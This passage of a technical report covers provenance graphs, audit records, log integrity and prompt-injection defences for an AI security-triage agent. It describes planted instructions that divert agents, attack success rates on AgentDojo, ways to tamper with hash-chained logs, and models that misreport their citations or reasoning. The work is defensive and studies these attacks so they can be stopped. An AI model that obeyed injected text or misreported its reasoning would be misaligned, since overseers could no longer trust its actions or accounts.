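A label shows that something untrusted influenced a verdict, but not what it was. To identify it, investigators need a record of the individual inputs and steps. The common standard for such records is W3C PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. It describes a history using three kinds of things: *entities* (pieces of data), *activities* (processes that use or produce data) and *agents* (people, organisations or programs responsible for activities). An agent in this sense need not involve AI.

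*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents by adding classes for the agent, its tool executions, its calls to a model, the prompts and the responses. The researchers developed it at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for scientific work such as metal 3D printing, in which a language model chooses settings for each layer. A bad choice on one layer can affect all the later ones, so the researchers want to trace errors back to their source.

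A simplified graph for one alert in the triage system could look like this:

```text
disconnect-LT-2041   wasAssociatedWith   triage-agent
disconnect-LT-2041   wasInformedBy       model-call-2
model-call-2         used                prompt-2
prompt-2             wasDerivedFrom      verdict-5521
verdict-5521         wasDerivedFrom      response-1
response-1           wasGeneratedBy      model-call-1
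model-call-1         used                prompt-1
prompt-1             wasDerivedFrom      alert-5521
prompt-1             wasDerivedFrom      asset-LT-2041
```

| Item in the graph | Kind in W3C PROV | Class in PROV-AGENT |
|---|---|---|
| `alert-5521`, `asset-LT-2041`, `verdict-5521` | Entity | DomainData |
| `prompt-1`, `prompt-2` | Entity | Prompt |
| `response-1` | Entity | ResponseData |
| `model-call-1`, `model-call-2` | Activity | AIModelInvocation |
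| `disconnect-LT-2041` | Activity | AgentTool |
| `triage-agent` | Agent | AIAgent |

The first line names the agent responsible, and the others trace the disconnection back to the data behind it. If an employee complains that LT-2041 was healthy, an investigator can follow the links to the exact alert and asset entry that the analytic part read. The graph has to point to saved copies, because the asset list may have changed since.

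The team can also follow the links in the other direction. Suppose a threat-report provider admits that it listed a harmless address as malicious. The team can start from that entry and find every prompt that included it, then every verdict and disconnection that followed. A chronological log contains much of the same information, but somebody would have to reconstruct the connections by hand.

Souza and colleagues capture most of this automatically. A short annotation on a tool makes the software record the tool's inputs and outputs, and a wrapper around the model records the prompt, the response, the model's name and settings such as temperature, which controls randomness. Their first implementation recorded only an identifier and a name for the agent. A SOC would also need the version of the agent's instructions, since changing them can alter verdicts. The evaluation showed that the graph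 can be used to trace causes and consequences. It did not measure how much the recording slows a system down or whether the graph helps investigators find errors faster.

### Why a model's citation is weak evidence

The graph shows that the alert was in the prompt, but it can't show that the alert affected the verdict, because a model's output may not depend on most of its prompt. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates provenance links by how they were created. The surrounding software *logs* some links as events happen, for example that a model call used a certain prompt. A person or another model *infers* others afterwards. The agent *declares* the rest, for example by citing a source, and these declared links are the weakest.

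A model generates citations in the same way as the rest of its answer, without looking up which passages influenced it. It may therefore cite a passage it did not use, or omit a stored note it acted on. Its written reasoning can misreport its sources in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that an agent with access to documents may still answer from its training, often without indicating this.

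Suppose the triage summary states that LT-2041 contacted a malicious server and cites a published threat report. An analyst could check three separate claims:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The report was in the prompt | Look it up in the log |
| The report supports the statement | Compare the two texts |
| The model relied on the report | Run the model with and without the report and compare the answers |

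All combinations are possible. For example, an instruction planted in the alert could cause the verdict "compromised", and the model could then cite a genuine report that supports it. The analyst could read the report, find it accurate and approve the disconnection. People usually check citations this way, but the check would not reveal that the attacker's text produced the verdict.

Testing whether the verdict depended on the report takes more work. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the team would have to compare several runs with the report and several without it. That is too much work for every alert but reasonable when investigating a serious mistake. Even then, two sources may each be enough to produce the verdict, in which case removing only one would not change it.

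Some simple measures still help. The analytic part can cite records by number, and ordinary software can reject any number that was not in the prompt. The software can also copy the cited passage from the stored record, so that the analyst reads the original text instead of the model's paraphrase. These checks guard against invented sources and altered quotations, but they do not detect a citation to a real source that played no part in the verdict.

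There is little evidence on how well complete lineage systems work. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, including 26 benchmarks and datasets, and found none that evaluated the whole chain from source to final result. They selected the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

### Evidence about models, tools and packages

In the graph, `model-call-1` depends on a model and on the software that calls it. If someone has replaced either, the rest of the lineage may be misleading even if it is accurate. Supply-chain evidence is meant to rule out such a replacement. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations verify the source of outside components, keep a registry of trusted ones and let agents use only approved versions of approved tools. The main kinds of evidence verify different things.

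A *software bill of materials* lists the components of a program and their versions. When researchers publish a flaw in a package, a company can search its lists to find the affected products. An *AI bill of materials* adds the model, the model it was adapted from and the datasets used in training. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe these. However, the supplier writes the list and can leave the training data section nearly empty.

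SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for evidence about how a package was built. A build service produces a statement that identifies the source code, the service and the build instructions. Build level 1 requires this statement. At level 2, a hosted service signs it, and at level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps. A company can then reject a copy of the triage software that was not built from its reviewed source code, but SLSA does not assess whether that code is safe.

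*Model signing* applies a similar idea to the files that contain a model's parameters. The publisher's software calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of every file and signs the list of hashes. The user's software recalculates the hashes before it loads the model, and any changed file gives a different hash. This protects a SOC that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. A SOC that uses a hosted model doesn't have the files to check, so it has to rely on the name and version that the provider reports.

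Tools need a further check because the model reads their descriptions, which an MCP server supplies and can later change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers publish tools with names similar to those of legitimate ones, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A changed description can also carry an injected instruction. To *pin* a description, the team stores a hash of the tool's name, description and input format when it approves the tool. The agent's software checks the hash each time it connects and refuses a changed tool until someone has reviewed it.

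Pinning tool descriptions also helps make the labels reliable. Costa and colleagues assume that these descriptions are trustworthy, so their guarantee does not hold if an attacker can rewrite one. But a pin covers only the text, so the operator of a remote tool can still change what the tool does without changing its description.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
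| Bill of materials | What the supplier lists as components | Whether the list is complete |
| SLSA statement | Which service built the package, and from which source | Whether the source code is safe |
| Model signature | That the files match those the key holder signed | How the model behaves |
| Pinned description | That the text matches what the team approved | What a remote tool does when the agent calls it |

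A valid signature shows that someone with a certain key signed exactly these bytes. The software must also confirm that the key belongs to the expected publisher, since an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key. Someone who steals the publisher's key can produce signatures that pass both checks. An old version with a known flaw keeps its valid signature, so the team has to check versions separately.

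A signature also doesn't show what happened before signing. If someone added poisoned examples to the training data, the publisher may sign the resulting model without knowing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. The triage agent could pass that test during a prompt injection attack, because the injection changes only what the model reads.

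## What an audit record must contain and how it is protected

Suppose an employee complains that the triage agent took a healthy laptop off the network. An investigator has to find out who asked for the disconnection, which agent and model version carried it out, what the agent had read, which policy allowed the action and what changed as a result. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, proposes a similar list and says the evidence should show the permissions in force when the agent acted. The team may have changed those permissions since, so the current settings are poor evidence of what the agent could do at the time.

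### From questions to fields

Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for audit records in their draft on agent identity. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, lists its seven items:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system the agent acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the decision to allow or refuse it
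- the time, and an identifier that links related records
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later revocation or repair, and its cause

The list does not include the model version, the agent's inputs or the result of the action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) found another gap in the draft's September version, which requires a record to include the action but not its arguments. A record could therefore meet the minimum by showing that the agent disconnected a computer, but not which one.

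*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a fuller format that includes a hash and an integrity label for every input and output, the results of any checks, and the number of times the agent has used an approval. Without that count, an agent that restarts after a crash may repeat an action that a person approved only once.

The sample record below covers the disconnection of LT-2041. The MCP server that offers the disconnection tool wrote the record. This server is called the *tool gateway* because every request to disconnect a computer passes through it.

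```json
{
  "record_id": "rec-48213",
  "trace_id": "alert-5521",
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:04:31Z",
  "writer": "device-tools",
  "requested_by": "analyst-17",
  "ticket": "INC-3307",
  "agent": "spiffe://company/soc/triage-agent",
  "action": {
    "tool": "device:isolate",
    "arguments": { "device": "LT-2041" }
  },
  "authorization": {
    "decision": "allow",
    "policy": "isolate-workstations",
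    "policy_version": 7,
    "token_id": "tok-7719",
    "token_expires": "2026-12-05T10:15:00Z",
    "times_used": 1
  },
  "result": {
    "before": "connected",
    "after": "isolated",
    "service_record": "dev-90412"
  },
  "reported_by_agent_software": {
    "model": "example-model-2026-11-02",
    "instructions_version": 14,
    "model_call": "model-call-2",
    "inputs": [
      { "id": "prompt-2", "hash": "7be1...04" },
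      { "id": "verdict-5521", "hash": "c93a...5f", "label": "endorsed" }
    ],
    "output": { "id": "response-2", "hash": "18d6...b7" }
  },
  "previous_hash": "5d0a...e2"
}
```

| Question | Fields | Where the gateway gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | `requested_by`, `ticket` | The signed token and the ticket system |
| Which agent and model acted? | `agent`, `model`, `instructions_version` | The token for the agent; the software around the model for the rest |
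| What had the agent read? | `inputs` | The software around the model |
| Which policy allowed it? | `authorization` | The policy decision point and the token |
| What changed? | `action`, `result` | The request, and the reply from the service that manages the company's computers |

The gateway can't check which model ran or what was in its prompt, so the record keeps those fields in a separate group that an investigator should trust less than the rest. The record lists inputs by identifier and hash, and their full text is stored separately. The investigator can follow the lineage graph from `verdict-5521` back to the alert.

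The gateway should also write a record when it refuses a request, since a run of refusals may be the first sign of a prompt injection. Changes to permissions need their own records, so that an investigator can read them in order and work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes four types of record: conversations and approvals, actions, delegations, and changes in authorisation.

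### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Teams can take many field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its basic unit is the *span*, a timed record of one operation. Spans that share an identifier form a *trace*, so one trace could show, in order, the lookups, model calls and tool call for alert 5521.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give these operations standard names. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies that the name of a model call's span should consist of the operation and the model. Greptime (2026) lists later additions to the conventions, covering MCP, document retrieval and tool calls.

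The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are not yet stable. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, still with the status "Development", and had no official release by 21 August. Names still change. For example, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a saved search for the old name would miss newer records. A team can avoid this by translating the names into its own fixed set before storing the records.

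A bigger problem is that monitoring data can be incomplete and still serve its purpose. Engineers diagnosing a slow system often keep only a sample of traces, but an investigator needs the one trace that led to the disconnection. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version of the conventions, also requires software that captures prompts and replies to let users turn capture off, partly for privacy. If capture is off, the trace records that a model call happened but not the model's input.

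Shah and Kathrotia point out that the conventions also lack integrity labels and a count of how many times an agent has used an approval. In their test, ordinary OpenTelemetry spans exposed 23% of planted faults, while Shah and Kathrotia's fuller records exposed 98%, but they designed both the faults and the records. A team can send these records as spans, so it can add the missing fields and keep its monitoring software.

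Formal standards are also unfinished. According to Zhao, in September 2026 ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was in final draft, and the European prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a proposal for an IETF group on agent auditing, lists a data model for records among the work still to do.

### Why one writer is not enough

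An agent's own log is usually the most detailed account of what it did, but the software that runs the agent writes it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Audit records can omit actions even without an attack. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one of the models that Dai and colleagues tested, SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. Only 33 of the 365 unaltered records in the study would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, but nothing in those 33 showed that anything was missing.

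The researchers found the gaps because they kept a second account, or *ledger*, outside the agent. A proxy recorded everything that passed between the agent and the model, and other software recorded the programs the agent started and the files it changed. An entry found only in the ledger suggests that the agent's record omits something, while an entry found only in the agent's record suggests that it was invented. Using rules fixed before the runs, the researchers compared the two accounts and detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks were short programming jobs, so the results may differ in a security operations centre.

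Recording the model's traffic alone was not enough. In one test, the researchers changed failed results to successes before they reached the model or the agent's record, so the proxy recorded the false results too. The record of the programs that had run revealed the change in all 11 cases where there was a failure to hide. The triage system therefore needs records in at least two places outside the agent. The proxy to the model service can record what both models read and replied, including the analytic part, which never reaches the tool gateway. The gateway and the service that manages the company's computers can record what happened to the laptop.

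The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise recommend independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but usually has several possible causes:

| Mismatch | Possible causes | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| The device service recorded a disconnection that is missing from the agent's log | The log lost an entry, the agent used another route, or an analyst used the same account | The identity in the device service's record |
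| The agent's log contains a disconnection that the device service did not record | The request failed, or the agent's software recorded a false result | The gateway's copy of the reply |
| The gateway recorded a disconnection, but the authorisation server has no matching token | The server lost part of its log, or the gateway accepted an invalid token | The server's log for the period, if it is complete |

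Zhao uses an invented case about emails to show that audit records disprove a claim more easily than they support it. Suppose the team tells an auditor that an analyst approved every server disconnection in November. One disconnection without an approval disproves this, provided the approval log is complete. To support the claim, the team must match every server disconnection in the device service's log to an approval. If an hour of the approval log is missing, it may be impossible to tell whether a disconnection in that hour was approved. The auditor should then report that the evidence is missing and treat the loss of the log as a separate failure.

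Comparing the logs works only if the systems that write them are independently controlled. An administrator who controls the agent, the gateway and the device service can make all three logs agree. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not protect against operators who all collude, or against a service that refuses to record what it did.

### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, which can save an investigator time. If the reasoning mentions a connection to a malicious server, the investigator can look for that connection in the firewall's log. A mismatch between a stated plan and the tool calls that followed is also worth an alert, and the joint guidance recommends checking for such mismatches.

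However, the reasoning does not establish why the agent acted. The model reads it before answering, so it can influence the answer, but like a model's citations, it may leave out other influences. An attacker could even plant an instruction in a log entry that tells the model what reasoning to write. Some providers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, although they do not measure how often this happens. In their design, the software around the model therefore writes the records. The log can still include the model's reasoning, in a field marked as the agent's own statement.

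That mark also matters if the team uses AI to review the logs. Dai and colleagues asked three models to investigate agents' records and identify which of their evidence was based on something other than the agent's own words. The models overestimated the share of such evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. Software should therefore label each passage with who wrote it.

### Hash chains

Independent records still need protection from later changes. A *hash chain* makes each record's hash depend on all the records before it:

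h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is a hash function, such as SHA-256, and h(i) is the hash stored with record i. The chain begins with an agreed starting value. Suppose an intruder changes "LT-2041" to "LT-2042" in the second of four records but leaves the stored hashes unchanged. The table uses invented two-character hashes; real ones are much longer.

| Record | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
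|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert 5521 arrives | 4f | 4f |
| 2. Gateway disconnects the laptop | a9 | 1c |
| 3. Analyst closes the ticket | 72 | e0 |
| 4. Technician reconnects the laptop | d3 | 58 |

The investigator recalculates the hashes from the start, and the first mismatch is at the edited record. Deleting a record from the middle or swapping two records also causes a mismatch.

An intruder can delete records from the end of a hash chain without breaking it. If records 3 and 4 are deleted, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and nothing in it shows that more records once followed. An intruder who can write to the log can also edit record 2 and recalculate every later hash. Storing the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't change it makes both kinds of tampering detectable. If another system holds "d3" as the latest hash, a shortened or rewritten chain will end in a different hash.

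Dai and colleagues used a public service to timestamp the latest hash in their ledger. The more often a team does this, the fewer records an intruder can remove unnoticed. If the triage system handles 5,000 alerts a day and makes 12 model calls for each, it writes 60,000 call records a day, or about 42 a minute. If the team stored a copy of the latest hash elsewhere every minute, an intruder could delete only about the last minute's records without detection.

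### Merkle trees

Checking one record against the end of a hash chain requires all the records after it. This is slow, and awkward when the records belong to different clients. A *Merkle tree* avoids the problem by combining hashes in pairs. For four records a, b, c and d, the top hash, called the *root*, is:

root = H( H( H(a), H(b) ), H( H(c), H(d) ) )

To prove that the log includes record c, the team gives the auditor c itself, the hash of d, and the combined hash of a and b. The auditor hashes c, combines that with the hash of d, combines the result with the hash of a and b, and compares the final hash with a root obtained earlier. The auditor does not need to read the other three records.

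Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 60,000 records needs a proof of about 16 hashes (log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9), or 512 bytes with 32-byte SHA-256 hashes. A managed security provider could use such a proof to show one client the record of a disconnection without revealing any other client's alerts.

The system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses both methods. It links records of agents' actions in a hash chain and groups them into Merkle trees, as Shah and Kathrotia describe. The root of a Merkle tree needs the same precaution as the end of a chain, because an intruder who can replace the root can build a new tree. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend a *transparency log* for important records. This is an append-only log that issues a receipt for each entry and is meant to prevent the operator from showing different histories to different auditors.

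Neither method shows that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the software wrote every record it should have. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, a coding assistant, after adding a hash chain to its records. They made aider omit the model's reply from its records in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but the ledger outside the agent exposed every omission and addition. A buyer told that a product has tamper-proof logs should therefore also ask which other system records the same events.

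### How much there is to store

With 5,000 alerts a day, 12 model calls per alert and 20 KB of text per call, the triage system produces:

5,000 × 12 × 20 KB = 1,200,000 KB = 1.2 GB a day

Much of this text repeats. Every call includes the developer's instructions, and later calls for an alert often include the results of earlier ones. Software can store each piece of text once under its hash and put only the hash in the records. If 70% of the text repeats earlier text, 30% remains:

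1.2 GB × 0.30 = 0.36 GB a day

That is about 131 GB a year instead of 438 GB. The audit records add little. Shah and Kathrotia measured an average of 524 bytes per record, so 60,000 records a day would take up about 31 MB. Agents that work from screenshots need far more storage, from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes for a thousand steps.

Storage is therefore affordable for a system of this size, but searching the text may cost more because many SIEM products charge by the volume of data they take in. A team can send the small records to the SIEM and keep the full text in cheaper storage, where investigators can fetch it by its hash. A provider should remove duplicates separately for each client, so that deleting one client's data cannot affect another's.

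Recording adds little delay. Most of the records that Shah and Kathrotia tested took 12 to 22 microseconds to write. In *Auditable Agents* (2026), checking tool calls before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records of them added 8.3 ms. Both delays are negligible compared with a model call that takes half a second or more.

### Retention, privacy and secrets

Beyond any legal minimum, how long a team should keep each kind of data depends on how late a problem may be discovered. Goli mentions a case in which an agent accessed an Australian government portal without authorisation and the responsible agency was notified 84 days later. By then, a team that deleted its prompts after 30 days could no longer have shown what such an agent had read.

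One compromise is to keep the small records for years and the full text for several months. After the team deletes the text, the remaining hash can confirm that a copy found elsewhere is genuine, but it cannot restore the text. When an investigation opens, the team should stop deleting data that the investigation may need. The team should also keep the text behind an agent's stored memory for as long as the memory exists, because without that text it may be impossible to trace the source of a false memory.

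The full text may include employees' emails, browsing history and customer data, so fewer people should have access to it than to the small records. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the content in shared records with hashes, or encrypting it so that only a particular auditor can read it. A hash can still reveal a short value such as a username, because anyone with a list of staff can hash every username and look for a match. *Keyed hashes*, which also depend on a secret key, prevent this as long as the key stays secret.

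Keeping personal data outside the hash chain also lets the team delete it without breaking the chain. If record 2 contains an employee's name, removing the name breaks the chain from that record onwards. When the record contains only a keyed hash of the name, the team can delete the name itself from separate storage without changing the record.

Logs can end up containing secrets. People sometimes type a password into the username field, the server logs the failed attempt, and the alert then carries the password into the model's prompt. Tool results may also contain API keys. The sample record contains the token's identifier instead of the token, so a thief who reads the log can't use the token to disconnect computers. Software should replace passwords and keys with markers before it sends an alert to the model. If it removes them only from the log, the log no longer matches what the model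 read, and the model provider has already received the secrets.

### Rerunning the model

Investigators may want to rerun a prompt to see whether the model reaches the same verdict. It may not, because models can respond randomly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also mention differences in the rest of the model's context and changes in its environment. Even with the randomness turned off, small differences in how shared hardware carries out the calculations can change the output. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model.

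Some of the relevant information may not be in the prompt. Model servers keep a cache of earlier calculations to save time. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which agents abandoned one line of work but the server kept the cache from it. The leftover cache changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. A rerun on a fresh server would not have reproduced those decisions, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording which cache and session the server used. Commercial providers often hide this information, in which case the record should at least show that it is unavailable.

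Reruns can still show how a model tends to behave. If the same model returns "compromised" in 19 of 20 runs on the saved prompt, the original verdict was probably not due to chance. If it does so in only 3 of 20, the team should stop relying on a single run for similar alerts. Neither result shows why the model gave its original answer.

The ordinary software around the model is easier to replay than the model itself. An investigator can feed the saved reply, `response-2`, into the same version of the gateway with the same policy and asset list, and check whether it again approves the disconnection of LT-2041. This requires the team to keep old versions of the software, the policies and the asset list along with the logs.

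## Controlled experiments on the controls

Researchers test controls on AI agents by trying to divert agents that use them. They give an agent a task, such as summarising a user's unread emails, and plant text in one of the emails that asks for something else, such as sending the inbox to an outsider. They run the same tasks with and without the control and usually report three figures:

- the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it
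- the share that it completes when the planted text is present
- the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the planted text asks

Completed tasks matter because nobody can divert an agent that does nothing, so such an agent would get a perfect score for security. *CapLite* (2026) gives an example from reruns of earlier defences on small models. One defence's software removed the first and last characters of each tool call, which were meant to be brackets. Small models often left the brackets out, and the agent then ran no tool.

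### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, a collection of simulated everyday tasks in which the agent works with emails and calendars, a bank account, travel bookings or the messaging service Slack. Each attacked case pairs an ordinary task with a planted goal. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 tasks and 629 attacked cases, and the later version that *AGENTCAP* (2026) used has 949 attacked cases. Code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether an email went out or money moved, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

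NIST's US AI Safety Institute used AgentDojo in January 2025 to test an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, while the testers' strongest new attack succeeded in 81%. Trying each attack up to 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, because the model's responses varied between attempts.

Repetition matters for a triage system because a stranger can send a public web server as many requests as they like. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of:

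1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

### Rules about tool calls

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, developed, puts a policy between an agent and its tools. The policy is a list of rules about tool names and their arguments. A rule could allow the triage agent to disconnect a computer only if the computer is LT-2041. The policy changes as the agent works:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes the first policy.
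2. Ordinary software checks every tool call. It applies rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message and can continue with its task.
3. After a tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the tool's result. If so, a model that does see the result proposes a new policy.
4. A *solver*, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the two policies.

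If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the software applies a new policy P′ automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. The system can therefore reduce the agent's permissions automatically, but can expand them automatically only if someone has configured it to approve every expansion.

Shi and colleagues did that in their main test to simulate a careless user. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The first policy alone, with no updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, which has ten agent scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules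 the researchers wrote by hand stopped those attacks too.

A human reviewer reduced the AgentDojo rate to 0%, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never grant unrestricted payments. Users who approve almost every prompt, as Claude Code users did, may be less careful. Only 6% of policy updates in the test needed approval, which is manageable for one person's office assistant. If each of the triage system's 5,000 daily alerts led to one update, the same share would require 300 approvals a day.

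*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. For example, a permission to read June's calendar applies whether the agent uses a programming interface or a web page. Each application supplies a function that lists the permissions a call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if none remain.

The evidence for AC4A is two demonstrations with GPT-5.4-mini, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. In the booking, the agent could read June's calendar but not July's, and it could not add an event until the user gave permission. Sharma and Grossman made the forbidden requests on purpose and did not measure an attack success rate. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works on real web pages, but not how often it would stop an attack or obstruct ordinary work.

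AC4A also has a weak default on web pages, because the agent can see any element that the configuration does not mention. This contradicts Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access by default. Permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent given permission to change one event could later delete another event on the same day.

### Tracking paths and separating applications

The same tool call can be safe or dangerous depending on what the agent read beforehand. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore built SEAgent, described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. It is a form of *mandatory access control*, in which a central policy binds every component and no agent can relax it. SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the action is, and how private and trustworthy its results are. It then graphs how information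 moves between tools, agents and databases. One of its policies blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change made after reading unfiltered outside data. This policy is a coarse version of the label rule.

IsolateGPT separates applications from one another instead. A central model, the hub, plans the work and assigns each part to an application that runs in its own environment with its own model. The hub flags a tool call outside its plan as a possible attack. This isolation limits what applications can learn from and do to each other, whereas a container or microVM limits what code can do to the host.

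Ji and colleagues measured an attack success rate on AgentDojo of 39.14% without a control, 0.82% with IsolateGPT and 0% with SEAgent. They measured usefulness on other tasks, mainly a version of API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks with 52 tools. The table shows the share of correct tool calls, the average time per task and the share of harmless tasks that each control wrongly classified as attacks.

| Tools needed | No control | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
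|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% correct; 10.8 s | 54% correct; 22.0 s; 5% false alarms | 75% correct; 9.0 s; no false alarms |
| Two | 79% correct; 10.4 s | 37% correct; 34.1 s; 18% false alarms | 71% correct; 11.2 s; no false alarms |
| Three or more | 63% correct; 15.5 s | 37% correct; 64.4 s; 6% false alarms | 68% correct; 12.8 s; 5% false alarms |

These results contradict *IsolateGPT* (2024), which reports protection without loss of functionality. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. According to Ji and colleagues, earlier work including IsolateGPT's used a small benchmark with simple tools, whereas API-Bank has more tasks that require several tools to work together. A design that separates applications is likely to perform worst on those tasks.

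SEAgent's results look better, but they also depend on the choice of tasks. If the email tool were labelled as a source of unfiltered outside data, a request to summarise unread emails and forward the summary would match SEAgent's forbidden path. Its 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many AgentDojo tasks the agent completed under the same policies. In the triage system, SEAgent's standard policy would block every automatic disconnection, much as the strict label rule would.

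Both of SEAgent's false alarms came after the agent consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would stop the false alarms, but it would also let planted text through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

SEAgent has a memory component that carries information between requests. In a separate test with this component on, average correctness was 68%, compared with 73% without SEAgent. For tasks with two tools, correctness fell from 74% to 50%. Average time rose from about 2 seconds to 3–6 seconds. In longer conversations among several agents, SEAgent used 32–39% fewer tokens than an unprotected system. However, the researchers ran that test without enforcing any policies because the simulated tools lacked the details needed for labels.

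### Planning before reading outside text

In CaMeL, the model that plans the work receives only the user's request and writes the steps as a program. A second model reads emails and other outside text but cannot call tools. Software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against a policy before making it.

*AgentSys* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini and found that it reduced the attack success rate from 30.66% to 0%. But when not under attack, the agent completed only 29.97% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 63.54% without it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), by contrast, describes the loss in completed tasks as comparatively modest. The choice of model may explain much of the disagreement, because CaMeL requires the model to write a program before seeing any of the data, and a small model is more likely to make mistakes in it.

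AgentSys's own design keeps outside text and subtask details out of the main agent's memory. It had an attack success rate of 0.78% and completed 64.36% of tasks, so security does not always reduce usefulness. However, such comparisons tend to favour the new system, because its designers know it better than the other systems they rerun.

CaMeL needs its policy checks as well as its fixed plan. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The plan fixes which tools run and in what order, but outside data can still supply their arguments. In a simulated smart home, Ji and colleagues got a CaMeL agent to give the wrong person access to the front door while correctly following its plan.

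The triage system has the same weakness if its plan is to read an alert and disconnect the computer named in it. Planted text could change the computer's name without changing the plan. The isolation plan prevents this by taking the name from the SIEM's record.

A few attacks still appear to succeed with the policies on. If a user asks an agent to make the payment described in a document, and the document is false, the agent makes the payment. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that much the same cases remained in four independent systems, which suggests a general limit of data-flow tracking rather than a flaw in one design. Another apparent success was a scoring error. The agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo's code counted the quotation as a successful attack.

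### Testing the audit record

To test audit records, researchers plant faults in an agent's work and check whether the records reveal them. Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 multi-step tasks, and their records exposed far more of the faults than ordinary monitoring data did. The researchers looked for faults wherever information moves, such as from a tool into the prompt or from the prompt into memory. At each move, the agent's software can let in unchecked content, lose information while rewriting it, or restore an earlier state incompletely.

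Agents shorten long sessions by summarising them, which can drop users' instructions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Suppose an analyst tells an investigating agent not to touch the finance department's servers until payday, but a later summary omits that instruction and the agent disconnects them. A log of tool calls would show the disconnection but not the lost instruction. A record of the text before and after summarising would show where the instruction was lost.

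Finding the step that caused a failure is harder than recording it. Shah and Kathrotia also cite a benchmark of tasks that groups of agents failed, on which the best of three early methods found the right step in only 14.2% of cases. Better records should help, but a team should test this with its own investigators.

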